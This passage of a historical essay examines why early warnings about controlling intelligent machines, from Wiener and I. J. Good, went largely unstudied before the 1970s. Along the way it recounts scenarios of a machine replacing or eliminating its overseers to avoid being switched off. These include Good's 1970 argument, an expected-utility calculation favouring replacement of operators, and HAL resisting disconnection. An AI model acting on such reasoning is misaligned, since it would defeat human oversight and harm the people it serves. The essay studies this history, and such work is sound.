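
### Half a sentence on control

The condition about docility takes up half a sentence in a section of about four pages on what such a machine would be worth. The paper has about 52 pages of text. Good gave roughly 20 of them to a theory of cell assemblies, which are groups of brain cells that fire together and may represent a word or an idea. He used another 11 pages to compare human memory with retrieving documents from a library.

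Good was specific about how to build the machine. He suggested linking its artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, and described a rule by which they might learn. The strength of each connection would change in fixed steps. A connection unused for some time would have a small chance of dropping one step, and a connection that contributed to a success would have a small chance of rising one. An engineer could have started testing that rule immediately, but Good wrote nothing nearly as definite about the machine's docility.

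Good does not return to the condition in his conclusions, which run to about two pages. When he mentions control there, he means the machine's control over its own computer and a control system in the brain.

Good considered that building an ultraintelligent machine might turn out badly. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that such a machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, and said that the human race might become redundant. He left these questions open, along with whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle one when it became obsolete.

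It would be unfair to fault Good's 1965 paper for concentrating on design, since that was its subject. He had already written about the social effects in a chapter of a 1962 book that he edited. In a passage that Barrat quotes, he predicted overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. He expected the machines to make useful suggestions about these problems too, so in both the chapter and the 1965 paper he left it to the machines to solve the problems they would cause.

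### What Good believed, from 1959 to 1998

Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wanted it built early because he believed human survival depended on it, but he never regarded it as safe. In a 1959 report for IBM, which lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is close to what Wiener asked for in *Science* the following year. It is a better starting point for research than docility, because someone could at least ask how to give a machine an aim.

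By 1970 Good had a more detailed argument. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. In 1982 he returned to his earlier approach. He wrote that philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, so one possibility was to build the machine first and ask it to solve the problem.

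According to Barrat, Good reversed himself in 1998, in a biography he wrote as part of his acceptance speech for an award from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The biography, which the Institute had requested, was in the third person, and nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. In it he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

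This account is fairly reliable. The words are Good's own, and Leslie Pendleton, his assistant of many years, remembered that he had changed his mind before she found the document for Barrat. Its main weakness is that the text comes only through Barrat, who was writing a book about the dangers of superintelligence and quoted only a few sentences. Virginia Tech reissued part of the 1965 paper in 2005, and the summary in Good's catalogue entry still opens with the claim about survival, but this is weak evidence of what he believed by then because reprints normally keep the original wording.

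Barrat calls the change in Good's view a U-turn, which seems too strong. Barrat says he had always grouped Good with the optimists, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome nearly forty years earlier. By 1998 Good thought the bad outcome was more likely, and for a different reason. In 1965 he had thought the outcome depended on whether the machine was docile, but he now expected rival countries to press ahead regardless, a problem no laboratory could have fixed.

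Barrat also dates the idea a little late. He traces it to Good's talks in 1962, after IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network of artificial neurons. But Good had already described the explosion in the 1959 report, and in the 1965 paper he cited his 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree as an earlier source for it. Hartree spoke in the BBC's series on computers that year.

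### Who took the paper up

Citation counts would be the best measure of the paper's influence before 2000, but the histories of the subject do not include them. The timeline by lukeprog does not show how many later writers had read Good.

Julius Lukasiewicz had almost certainly read Good's paper. In 1974 he wrote that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is nearly Good's opening sentence, and added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. He used the idea to argue that nobody could predict what such a machine would do. In 1988 Hans Moravec, who worked on robots, reasoned much as Good had about survival. He accepted that intelligent machines threaten people's existence but thought a culture without them would sooner or later be destroyed by a virus or an asteroid. In 1993 Vinge disagreed with Good about docility.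 He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and said anyone in that position would eventually talk their way out.

In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any nation led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the others, and that somebody would therefore build one sooner or later. Good reached much the same conclusion in 1998.

In the passages lukeprog quotes, these writers predicted the future or argued about whether to go ahead, and none of them proposed an experiment or a theorem. The Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology, also debated such ideas on a mailing list they started in 1991, at first in private. Published quotations therefore understate how much people discussed Good's argument, but nobody could make a research career out of a private mailing list.

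Good did little to connect his work with the earlier warnings. His more than one hundred references include Samuel's 1959 study of checkers but nothing by Wiener or by Turing, his wartime colleague. The 2005 reissue of the paper was three pages long, so its publisher seems to have thought readers didn't need most of the paper's theory of the brain.

### What makes a problem doable

Scientists rarely choose a problem for its importance alone. In a 1987 article, *Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura argued that a problem is doable when work at three levels fits together. A researcher must be able to carry out the experiment, a laboratory must have the staff, equipment and money for it, and sponsors, journals and other laboratories must have a use for the result.

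A ready-made method helps draw researchers to a problem. Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* showed a year later that many laboratories took up research on oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer, because the theory came with standard techniques for manipulating DNA. A laboratory could adopt both the theory and the techniques and fit them to its own line of work.

By 1964 artificial intelligence researchers had a method they could reuse. They took a well-defined task, wrote rules of thumb for it and ran them on a digital computer. Burck describes programs of this kind that proved theorems in logic, answered questions about baseball and predicted which shares an investment officer would buy for a client. Anyone with access to a machine could try the method on a new task and publish the result. Good and Wiener offered no comparable method to readers who were persuaded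 by their warnings.

### An experiment for 1965

Wiener demanded that a machine's purpose be the one people really desire. A researcher could have studied this by asking how far a learning machine strays from what its owner wants when its stated goal is slightly wrong, and whether more learning makes this worse. Such a study requires a system that learns and acts, a formal objective, a way to detect failure and a journal to publish the result.

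| Requirement | In checkers, by 1965 | In the cases that worried Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| A system that learns and acts | Samuel's program | None in use, as far as Wiener knew |
| A formal objective | Win the game; score each position by weighted factors | Nobody could write down what a country wants from a war |
| A way to observe failure | Count the lost games | Operators might see it only after the damage |
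| A journal | The *IBM Journal of Research and Development* had printed Samuel's study in 1959 | *Science* had printed Wiener's argument |

The checkers program even had a mild form of the problem. It chose moves by scoring each position on such things as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It occasionally reviewed past games and adjusted the weight of each factor to match the games it had won. The score was a proxy for winning, but Wiener reported that it worked less well late in the game. With few pieces left, the same weights no longer measured what mattered, and the machine was clumsy at finishing off an opponent it had nearly beaten.

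Researchers could have deliberately widened the gap between the program's goal and their own by telling it to capture as many pieces as possible when they cared only about winning. They could have recorded captures and wins as the program learned. If captures had risen while wins fell, they would have had a small-scale version of Wiener's bottle factory. They could then have let the program look further ahead and checked whether the gap grew.

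This experiment is much easier to think of now than it was then, and it might not have impressed anybody. A programmer's colleagues would already have known that a machine with the wrong score plays badly, and they would have advised changing the score. In checkers that is a complete answer, because everyone agrees on what winning is. In Fujimura's terms, the first two levels were in place but the third was missing, because other researchers wanted programs that played better and would have had no use for a demonstration of how to make one play worse.

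Outside games, nobody knew how to write the objective. Burck discusses an article in *Science* in which David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler warned that a computer plotting a new highway's route might consider only physical factors and overlook how ugly the result would be. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist at MIT, thought that standards for social and military decisions were as subtle as human thinking, and he doubted that anybody would soon program human motives into a machine. Both points are close to Wiener's. They also show why a sympathetic researcher might have stopped there, since the next step was to formalise human motives and Neisser had given a reason to think nobody could do that soon.

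Burck was less worried than Johnson and Kobler. He complained that they drew their warnings "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", though he conceded that only a fool would ignore them. He expected companies that left their judgement to a computer to lose out to competitors. His complaint about experience was fair in 1964, and even a small checkers experiment would have begun to answer it.

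### Theory without a machine

The lack of a working machine does not fully excuse theorists, who could have studied the problem without one. Decision theory, game theory and control engineering all existed by 1965, and each could have helped with part of the problem.

Good knew decision theory well. In his 1965 paper he stated its central rule, that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. He could have used this rule to make his later point about the power switch. Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will. If it leaves them alone, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. If it first replaces them with robots, the delay lowers its chance from 90 to 85 per cent, which is still better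 than 63. The rule therefore favours replacing the operators, even though nobody gave the machine a wish to survive.

This also bears on Samuel's view that a machine has no will of its own. In his 1960 reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he allowed that a machine may have "subsidiary intentions" derived from those of its programmer. He found this reassuring. But in the example, getting rid of the operators is a subsidiary intention that follows from an ordinary goal. Working out which intentions follow from which goals would have been a respectable problem in decision theory.

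Game theory was less useful. In his 1960 article, Wiener concluded that it did not describe the machines people were building. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, each player chooses the best move against the opponent's best replies. This works for noughts and crosses, but checkers players cannot calculate far enough ahead, so good players rely on incomplete judgements and what they know of their opponents. Wiener's example was Admiral Nelson, who took risks because he knew how inexperienced the enemy fleets were. Wiener wanted a theory that included learning from past games, and he thought looking for a policy that was best at every level would lead only to confusion.

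Control engineers could have calculated how a machine's speed limits the time available to stop it. If a machine does damage at a rate *r*, and its operators take a time *d* to notice and stop it, the total damage is *r* × *d*. An owner who can tolerate at most an amount *B* of damage must therefore have it stopped within *B*/*r*. A factory that makes 10,000 unwanted bottles a day will have made 1.8 million after 180 days, and one ten times as fast will have made as many after 18. To keep the damage the same, operators must respond faster in proportion to the machine's speed. Somebody may have been working on this, because Burck wrote in 1964 that military and computer experts were "already studying the problems raised by the speed of the machines", though he gave no names or results.

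Theorists could have shown why a machine with the wrong goal is dangerous and why an off switch may fail, although they could not have said how to write down the right goal. Explaining the dangers would still have given others something to build on or attack. There is little sign that anyone tried, apart from a remark McCarthy made in 1972 about a machine that controls whoever rewards it. Researchers wrote technical agendas for the problem only after 2008.

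Good came very close to Wiener's problem in the 1965 paper. Wiener had described a badly stated purpose as a failure of communication between a person and a machine. Good devoted a section to how a machine might represent the meaning of a statement, and suggested measuring it by how much the statement changes the probability of each thought that could come next. He observed that people feel they have understood a statement when it affects them in the way they think the speaker intended. Then he wrote, "But I shall ignore these intentions", and defined meaning only by its effect on the listener. This was a reasonable simplification in a theory of memory, but it left out the speaker's intentions, which were central to Wiener's problem.

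## The film 2001 and the association with science fiction

Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, who both wrote about whether people could control intelligent machines, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which opened in April 1968 and showed a computer killing its crew. Even around this film, there is little sign that researchers ignored the danger because it sounded like fiction. Minsky and Good were happy to be associated with the film, and few critics on record before 2015 answered a warning about control just by calling it science fiction.

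### What Kubrick's advisers told him

In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011, Minsky recalled that Kubrick first came to him about computer graphics. Kubrick was touring laboratories to find out whether computers could draw the film's images. He decided that animators would do it better, but he became curious about AI and invited Minsky to the studio. Kubrick asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be very good but doubted that they would understand much of what they were saying. Minsky said that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL, the film's computer.

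Good's contribution is less clear. An archive blog at Virginia Tech, where he taught from 1967, confirms that he consulted for Kubrick before he left England. Its writer presumes that Good's ideas strongly influenced HAL, but there seems to be no record of what he told Kubrick.

Kubrick also wanted help from IBM. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces a memo of September 1965 in which he asked his colleague Roger Caras whether the company could lend him such an expert. After the script changed, he asked Caras whether IBM knew that a main theme was now "a psychotic computer". *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) quotes the reply from Kubrick's archive, in which Caras said he had told IBM's director of public relations that HAL causes human deaths. He added that IBM did not mind as long as nobody connected its name with the failure. According to Abrams, IBM still demanded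 that the film-makers remove its logos from the spaceship's instrument panels, and it advised its employees not to see the film. IBM was evidently worried about its reputation, but the memos Abrams quotes do not discuss whether a real computer might behave like HAL.

### Why HAL kills the crew

HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault that the two astronauts on duty cannot find, and they discuss disconnecting HAL. It then kills one of them and three others who are hibernating, and the survivor, Dave Bowman, shuts it down.

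Kubrick and his co-writer, the science fiction novelist Arthur C. Clarke, gave different explanations for HAL's killings. In an interview from 1968 and 1969, printed in Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick said that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. He claimed that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was cleverer than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop something like emotions. In Clarke's novel, published in July 1968, HAL has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts. In a passage that Dennett quotes in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), Clarke blames the conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth".

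Clarke's version is much closer to Wiener's warning. HAL's owners gave it instructions it could not reconcile, and it acted in a way they would never have approved. Kubrick's version has less to do with the published warnings, since neither Wiener nor Good thought a machine needed feelings to be dangerous. A viewer who doubted that a computer could have a nervous breakdown might reasonably have stopped worrying. But the film also showed a machine resisting disconnection, two years before Good argued that a machine could outmanoeuvre whoever controlled its power switch.

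### Clarke's essay in *Playboy*

Clarke presented the subject as science as well as fiction. In *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay in the December 1968 issue of *Playboy*, he wrote that the computer had moved thinking machines out of fantasy and into "the forefront of scientific research". He described Turing's test and explained how machines that improved themselves could soon surpass people. He also quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire". Good had added that fire once helped people keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals.

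Earlier in the essay, Clarke quoted Minsky, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop improving. Minsky left open whether people could keep some control over them, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke thought very few, if any, studies of the social effects of computers had faced this problem.

Clarke blamed the speed of the electronic revolution, which had left the people involved barely enough time to think about the present. He also blamed the weakness of existing computers for "a false sense of security", which people reinforced by telling stories about machines that sent legal threats over debts of $0.00. He didn't cite the subject's association with science fiction as a reason, though as a science fiction writer he was well placed to notice if scientists were avoiding the subject because of it.

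The essay was a weak warning about control. Clarke quoted Good's line about the last invention without the condition that the machine be docile. He proposed no research on keeping control, and soon moved on to leisure, unemployment and how many people an automated world would need. He thought a million might be enough, and hoped that the machines would not order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150. He also expected specially educated apes to take over some manual jobs. Computer scientists could easily have used passages like these to dismiss the essay.

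### How researchers used HAL

Minsky, at least, was not embarrassed by the film. BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018) describes a 2014 interview in which he praised Kubrick's "very sensitive treatment of speculations about the future". He had money and a laboratory, and he had remarked in print about losing control of machines, so fear of seeming fanciful is a poor explanation for why he did not start a project on that risk.

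Other specialists mostly used HAL to measure progress. In 1997 MIT Press published *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of essays comparing HAL with real computers. In a review of the book, Yee (1997) wrote that writers on the physics of *Star Trek* had to write tongue in cheek, whereas *2001* was "not at all embarrassing" as a starting point for a book on AI. The Computer History Museum's *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (2001) judged that real machines had passed HAL at chess but were far behind it in speech, vision and common sense.

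The philosopher Daniel Dennett did discuss HAL's killings in his chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, asking whether HAL could have the guilty mind that the law requires for murder. He argued that this would require HAL to have beliefs about its own beliefs, and he saw little sign of such beliefs in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. But Dennett was asking whom to blame after a machine kills, which is a different problem from how to prevent the killing.

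More recently, Science on Screen's *2001* event used HAL to introduce the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The film had always shown a version of this problem, but by the time of the event there was a research field that the film could illustrate.

### Publicity and dismissal

A story can spread a warning and make people take it more seriously. It can also make it easy for experts to dismiss the warning as science fiction instead of answering it.

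There is good evidence that fiction publicized the idea. Kubrick told Gelmis that he wanted people to think about what it would be like "to share a planet with such creatures". The film grossed $3 million in its first eleven weeks, by Abrams's figures, and Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) describes HAL as a shock to audiences who were used to robots that were stronger than they were smart. Clarke's essay took Good's argument from a specialist volume to the readers of a popular magazine.

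Publicity does not guarantee that people take in the warning. Wolfram (2018), in *Learning about the Future from 2001*, recalls seeing the film at eight because he was studying everything he could about space. He later became a well-known computer scientist, but people can be interested in computers without worrying about how to control them.

Clear cases of critics dismissing the warnings as science fiction are harder to find, especially early ones. When Arthur Samuel told Wiener in 1960 that "a machine is not a genie", he was answering Wiener's own comparison, and he gave technical reasons. The sharpest insult in Clarke's essay comes from Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who wrote of a "rabid fringe", but he meant people who thought computers were already thinking, which is a separate claim. McCarthy used the phrase "science fiction" in a letter in 1972. In 2004 Jack Copeland called Turing's vision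 of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff", which comes closer to rejecting an idea because of its association with fiction.

In 2009 a panel of AI researchers said it was sceptical of the radical views of "futurists and science-fiction authors". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the statement, in which the panel also doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The reference to science-fiction authors was dismissive, but the panel also judged the claim itself.

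Yampolskiy also lists about three dozen insulting descriptions of AI risk and the people who worry about it. Only two clearly refer to fiction: "Terminator-like fantasies" and a "Frankenstein complex". The others include "luddite", "crypto-religious", "technopanic" and "nonsense". He collected them to criticise the sceptics, so the list isn't a fair sample of what they say. Even so, critics had many ways to be rude without mentioning fiction, and many of the objections he classifies are substantive, such as the claims that superintelligence is too far away or that people could always turn it off.

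This evidence is clearly incomplete, since a scientist who put down Good's paper after a page because it read like a novel would have left no record of doing so. The science fiction label may have lost the warnings some readers this way, and it probably did more harm to people without Minsky's reputation.

### What surveys and experiments show

There is little direct evidence on whether fiction changes how seriously people take AI risk. No experiment seems to have shown people a film about a dangerous machine and then measured how likely they think such a disaster is. Surveys such as *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), which used a nationally representative online panel in the United States, can link science fiction viewing to attitudes toward AI. But they cannot easily show whether films change people's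 minds or people choose films that suit their existing views.

In the most useful recent study, *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The researchers asked them to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, and separately asked what they really expected.

| What the students said or did | Number out of 60 |
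|---|---|
| Mentioned science fiction without prompting | 50 |
| Said science fiction had not influenced them | 8 |
| Said this but still brought it up unprompted | 7 |
| Called it entirely unrealistic | 6 |
| Called it highly realistic | 2 |

Most of the students thought that films exaggerate real problems. They typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, so the films made the danger vivid but not urgent. A few disliked the films' gloom so much that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. This is plausible, but the interviews did not measure it, and students in the 2020s may not think like computer scientists in the 1960s.

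Research on autonomous weapons tests the effect of a label more directly. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", which Good Authority describes as a way of attracting public attention. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that support for the campaign was the same whether a survey used that name or "fully autonomous weapons". The name did seem to affect media coverage. It apparently helped the campaign to be heard without making the public more frightened or more dismissive, although experts might react differently.

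A related worry is that dramatic scenarios distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, 2025). Those who read apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present dangers. The experiments used warnings about the real world, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a novel or a film.

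### Other subjects that began as stories

Nuclear war was also a stock subject of fiction, and Kubrick had just made a film about it. He began *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) as a serious treatment of accidental nuclear war, but he kept throwing out ideas because people would laugh at them, he told Gelmis. He then decided that these were the most truthful ones and made a comedy. Its association with fiction did not stop governments from studying the danger of nuclear war. In a 1965 interview quoted in The Marginalian's *November 27, 1965* (2013), Kubrick said that people had put a lot of effort into imagining nuclear accidents and protecting against them. Strategists even worked by making up war scenarios, though he thought they were never as inventive as reality.

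The comparison is not entirely fair, because the bombs already existed. Space travel is closer to thinking machines, since novelists wrote about it long before anyone could do it. Governments paid for it anyway, partly because the same rockets could carry weapons. By the 1960s the association with fiction was respectable enough that Kubrick could hire Frederick Ordway and Harry Lange, who had both worked at NASA with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Such an association evidently does little harm to a subject with powerful sponsors and a practical use.

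The history of artificial intelligence research is the strongest evidence that the stigma of science fiction was not a main cause. Thinking machines were as much a part of science fiction as rebellious ones, usually in the same stories. Yet the American military spent heavily on research into thinking machines from 1962, and McCarthy and Minsky built laboratories and careers on it. If the association with fiction did not stop them from trying to build something like HAL, it was probably not the main reason they did not study how to control it. Critics who called the danger science fiction were probably mostly expressing doubts they already had about how soon such a machine would exist or whether it could have aims of its own.

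## Failed forecasts, the Lighthill report and the AI winters

The weakness of early computers explains more about why the warnings were neglected than failed forecasts do. In the 1960s a well-informed person could see that no machine was close to taking over, and Claude Shannon gave this as a reason not to worry yet. Several confident forecasts about AI did fail, and this probably reduced people's trust in any talk of superhuman machines. But hardly anyone had worked on how to control such machines before the forecasts failed, when researchers were most confident and had plenty of money.

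### The forecasts

The most famous forecasts come from a speech that Herbert Simon gave at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. He and Allen Newell published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years (long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957*, 2020). Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of many other forecasts. The last forecast in the table comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

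| Forecaster | Forecast | Due by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Hard to judge, because they set no test |
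| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Missed, though computer models did influence psychology |
| Simon, 1960, reprinted in 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978", referring to an explosion of machine-made science | 1978 | Missed |
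| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life*, 1970 | "In from three to eight years" there will be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | Missed, and Minsky denied having said it |

Simon's 1960 forecast is less extreme in context, because he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. He never gave up the 1957 predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him in 1998 to ask for a source, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

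Some people distrusted the predictions before any of them could fail, so their distrust can't have come from broken promises. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote a 1958 letter from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who thought it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell summed up Bellman's view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958).

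Good's record bears more directly on the warnings than any other forecaster's, because he had put dates on his own. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, that is, between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Anyone who tracked his forecasts had a reason to take him less seriously.

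### The *Life* article

Darrach's article includes some of the period's strongest warnings about losing control of machines, most of them attributed to Minsky. According to the article, a machine of average intelligence would educate itself to genius level within months, and people's limited minds might be unable to control it. A computer told to check its decisions for their value to human beings could, without any malice, write a program that cancelled the instruction. Switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Once computers had control, people would survive "at their sufferance", perhaps as pets. Minsky also supposedly said that he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again".

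It is hard to know how much of this Minsky said. He wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the three-to-eight-year forecast "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust Darrach, who misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, but according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also described watching it push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

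Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, so it is unclear whether Minsky also denied the remarks about control. They are at least in character, since Arthur C. Clarke had quoted him in 1968 making similar but milder remarks.

Readers who learned that Minsky had disowned the article's forecast had good reason to also doubt the warnings printed beside it. AI researchers felt that Darrach had lied about them, and some may have become more careful about discussing superhuman machines with journalists.

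### What programs could do around 1970

The best programs of the time did well on very narrow tasks. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), Donald Michie of Edinburgh University described several. DENDRAL identified certain classes of organic compounds from laboratory measurements better than postdoctoral chemists did. Samuel's checkers program had reached the level of a good county player. A Stanford robot could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, entirely by touch.

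Ordinary language was much harder. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, whose program at MIT could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table. In the example, councillors refused some women a permit for a demonstration, either because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated revolution. A reader knows at once that "they" means the councillors in the first case and the women in the second, but a program would need to know a good deal about politics to work this out.

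The main technical obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a chess player has about 30 legal moves in every position. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means examining 30 × 30, or 900, positions. Six moves ahead, the number is 729 million, and eight moves ahead, it is about 656 billion. A computer that examined 10,000 positions a second would need about 20 hours for six moves and two years for eight. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two moves further in the same time.

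Programs got around the combinatorial explosion, which Michie called the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher, by using human knowledge to rule out most of the possibilities. DENDRAL, for instance, used stored knowledge of chemistry to exclude unstable molecules. But that knowledge was no help with chess or conversation, so researchers had to start again with each new subject.

Anyone who understood this could reasonably conclude that Good's ultraintelligent machine was a long way off. That was a weaker answer to Wiener's warning, because even a narrow program could be dangerous in his sense if somebody trusted it with a factory or a missile system. But few people had yet given a learning program such a job, so his problem did not look urgent either.

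### Three critics

American officials lost patience with machine translation before any other part of the field. They had asked a committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories to examine it. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), considered how much translation was needed and compared machines with human translators. The committee counted only useful translations that no person had edited. By that standard, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*, nobody had translated general scientific text by machine, and there was no immediate prospect of it. An earlier committee statement, Pierce (1965), cited as proof a Georgetown University project that still could not meet that standard after eight years of work.

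According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and interest in it became "almost shameful". This is good evidence that a broken promise can make a whole subject embarrassing. But the embarrassment was about translation, and the Pentagon kept funding AI.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field more broadly in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 RAND Corporation report that he expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that programs had stalled after quick early gains because people handle context and ambiguity in ways that nobody had reduced to explicit rules. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s. AI researchers rarely answered Dreyfus, and when they did, they often misstated his arguments.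 There is no sign that his criticism reduced their funding.

James Lighthill's report had a larger effect. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, spent two months reading about the field and writing to researchers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) records that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

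His survey, printed with several replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), approved of research on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, although he thought both had achieved less than people had hoped. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect them, which he called building robots and took to include general problem-solving. He thought it had failed mainly because researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. The best chess programs played only as well as county club players, and a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aims, and that the other two kinds could hardly flourish without it.

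Lighthill's survey contains the clearest example of the credibility discount. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that it might be wise to compare past predictions with what had happened since. This was a fair response to a predicted date, but he did not discuss whether such machines could escape control, even though Good and Minsky were among the people he thanked for their help. He also refused to consider anything after the end of the century because he thought it too uncertain to mention. Like the ten-year limit on the automation commission, this cutoff would have excluded the question of control even if he had trusted the forecasters.

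The report made British academics and funders lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, and it spoiled Michie's plans at Edinburgh. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. Large-scale funding returned with the Alvey Programme, whose part on knowledge-based systems grew out of a meeting in September 1982.

Failed forecasts were probably only part of the reason for the cuts. Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer.

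### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 but concludes that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. Most early AI publications gave no estimate of how soon machines would match people. Of the 65 published forecasts in a collection he examined, only five came from the first AI scientists before 1971. Sceptics may have had less reason to publish a forecast, so the famous quotations could make the field look more confident than it was.

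The optimists also failed to persuade some people who heard them in person. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told Pierce, who later chaired the translation committee, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Shannon, who was also there, thought Pierce's position very sound.

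Some of the founders were real enthusiasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But opinion was still divided in 1972, when about a quarter of the computer scientists in a small poll expected human-level machines within 20 years. If many experts never believed the forecasts, the forecasts' failure can't have changed as many minds as the story of a great disillusionment suggests.

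### The warnings during the booms

The AI winters alone do not explain the neglect, because people did not take up the warnings during the first boom either. Between 1956 and 1973, Wiener published in *Science*, Good described the intelligence explosion, and *Life* and *Playboy* carried the idea to millions of readers. Researchers had generous military grants, and a few expected human-level machines within their own careers. Yet nobody started a research programme on control.

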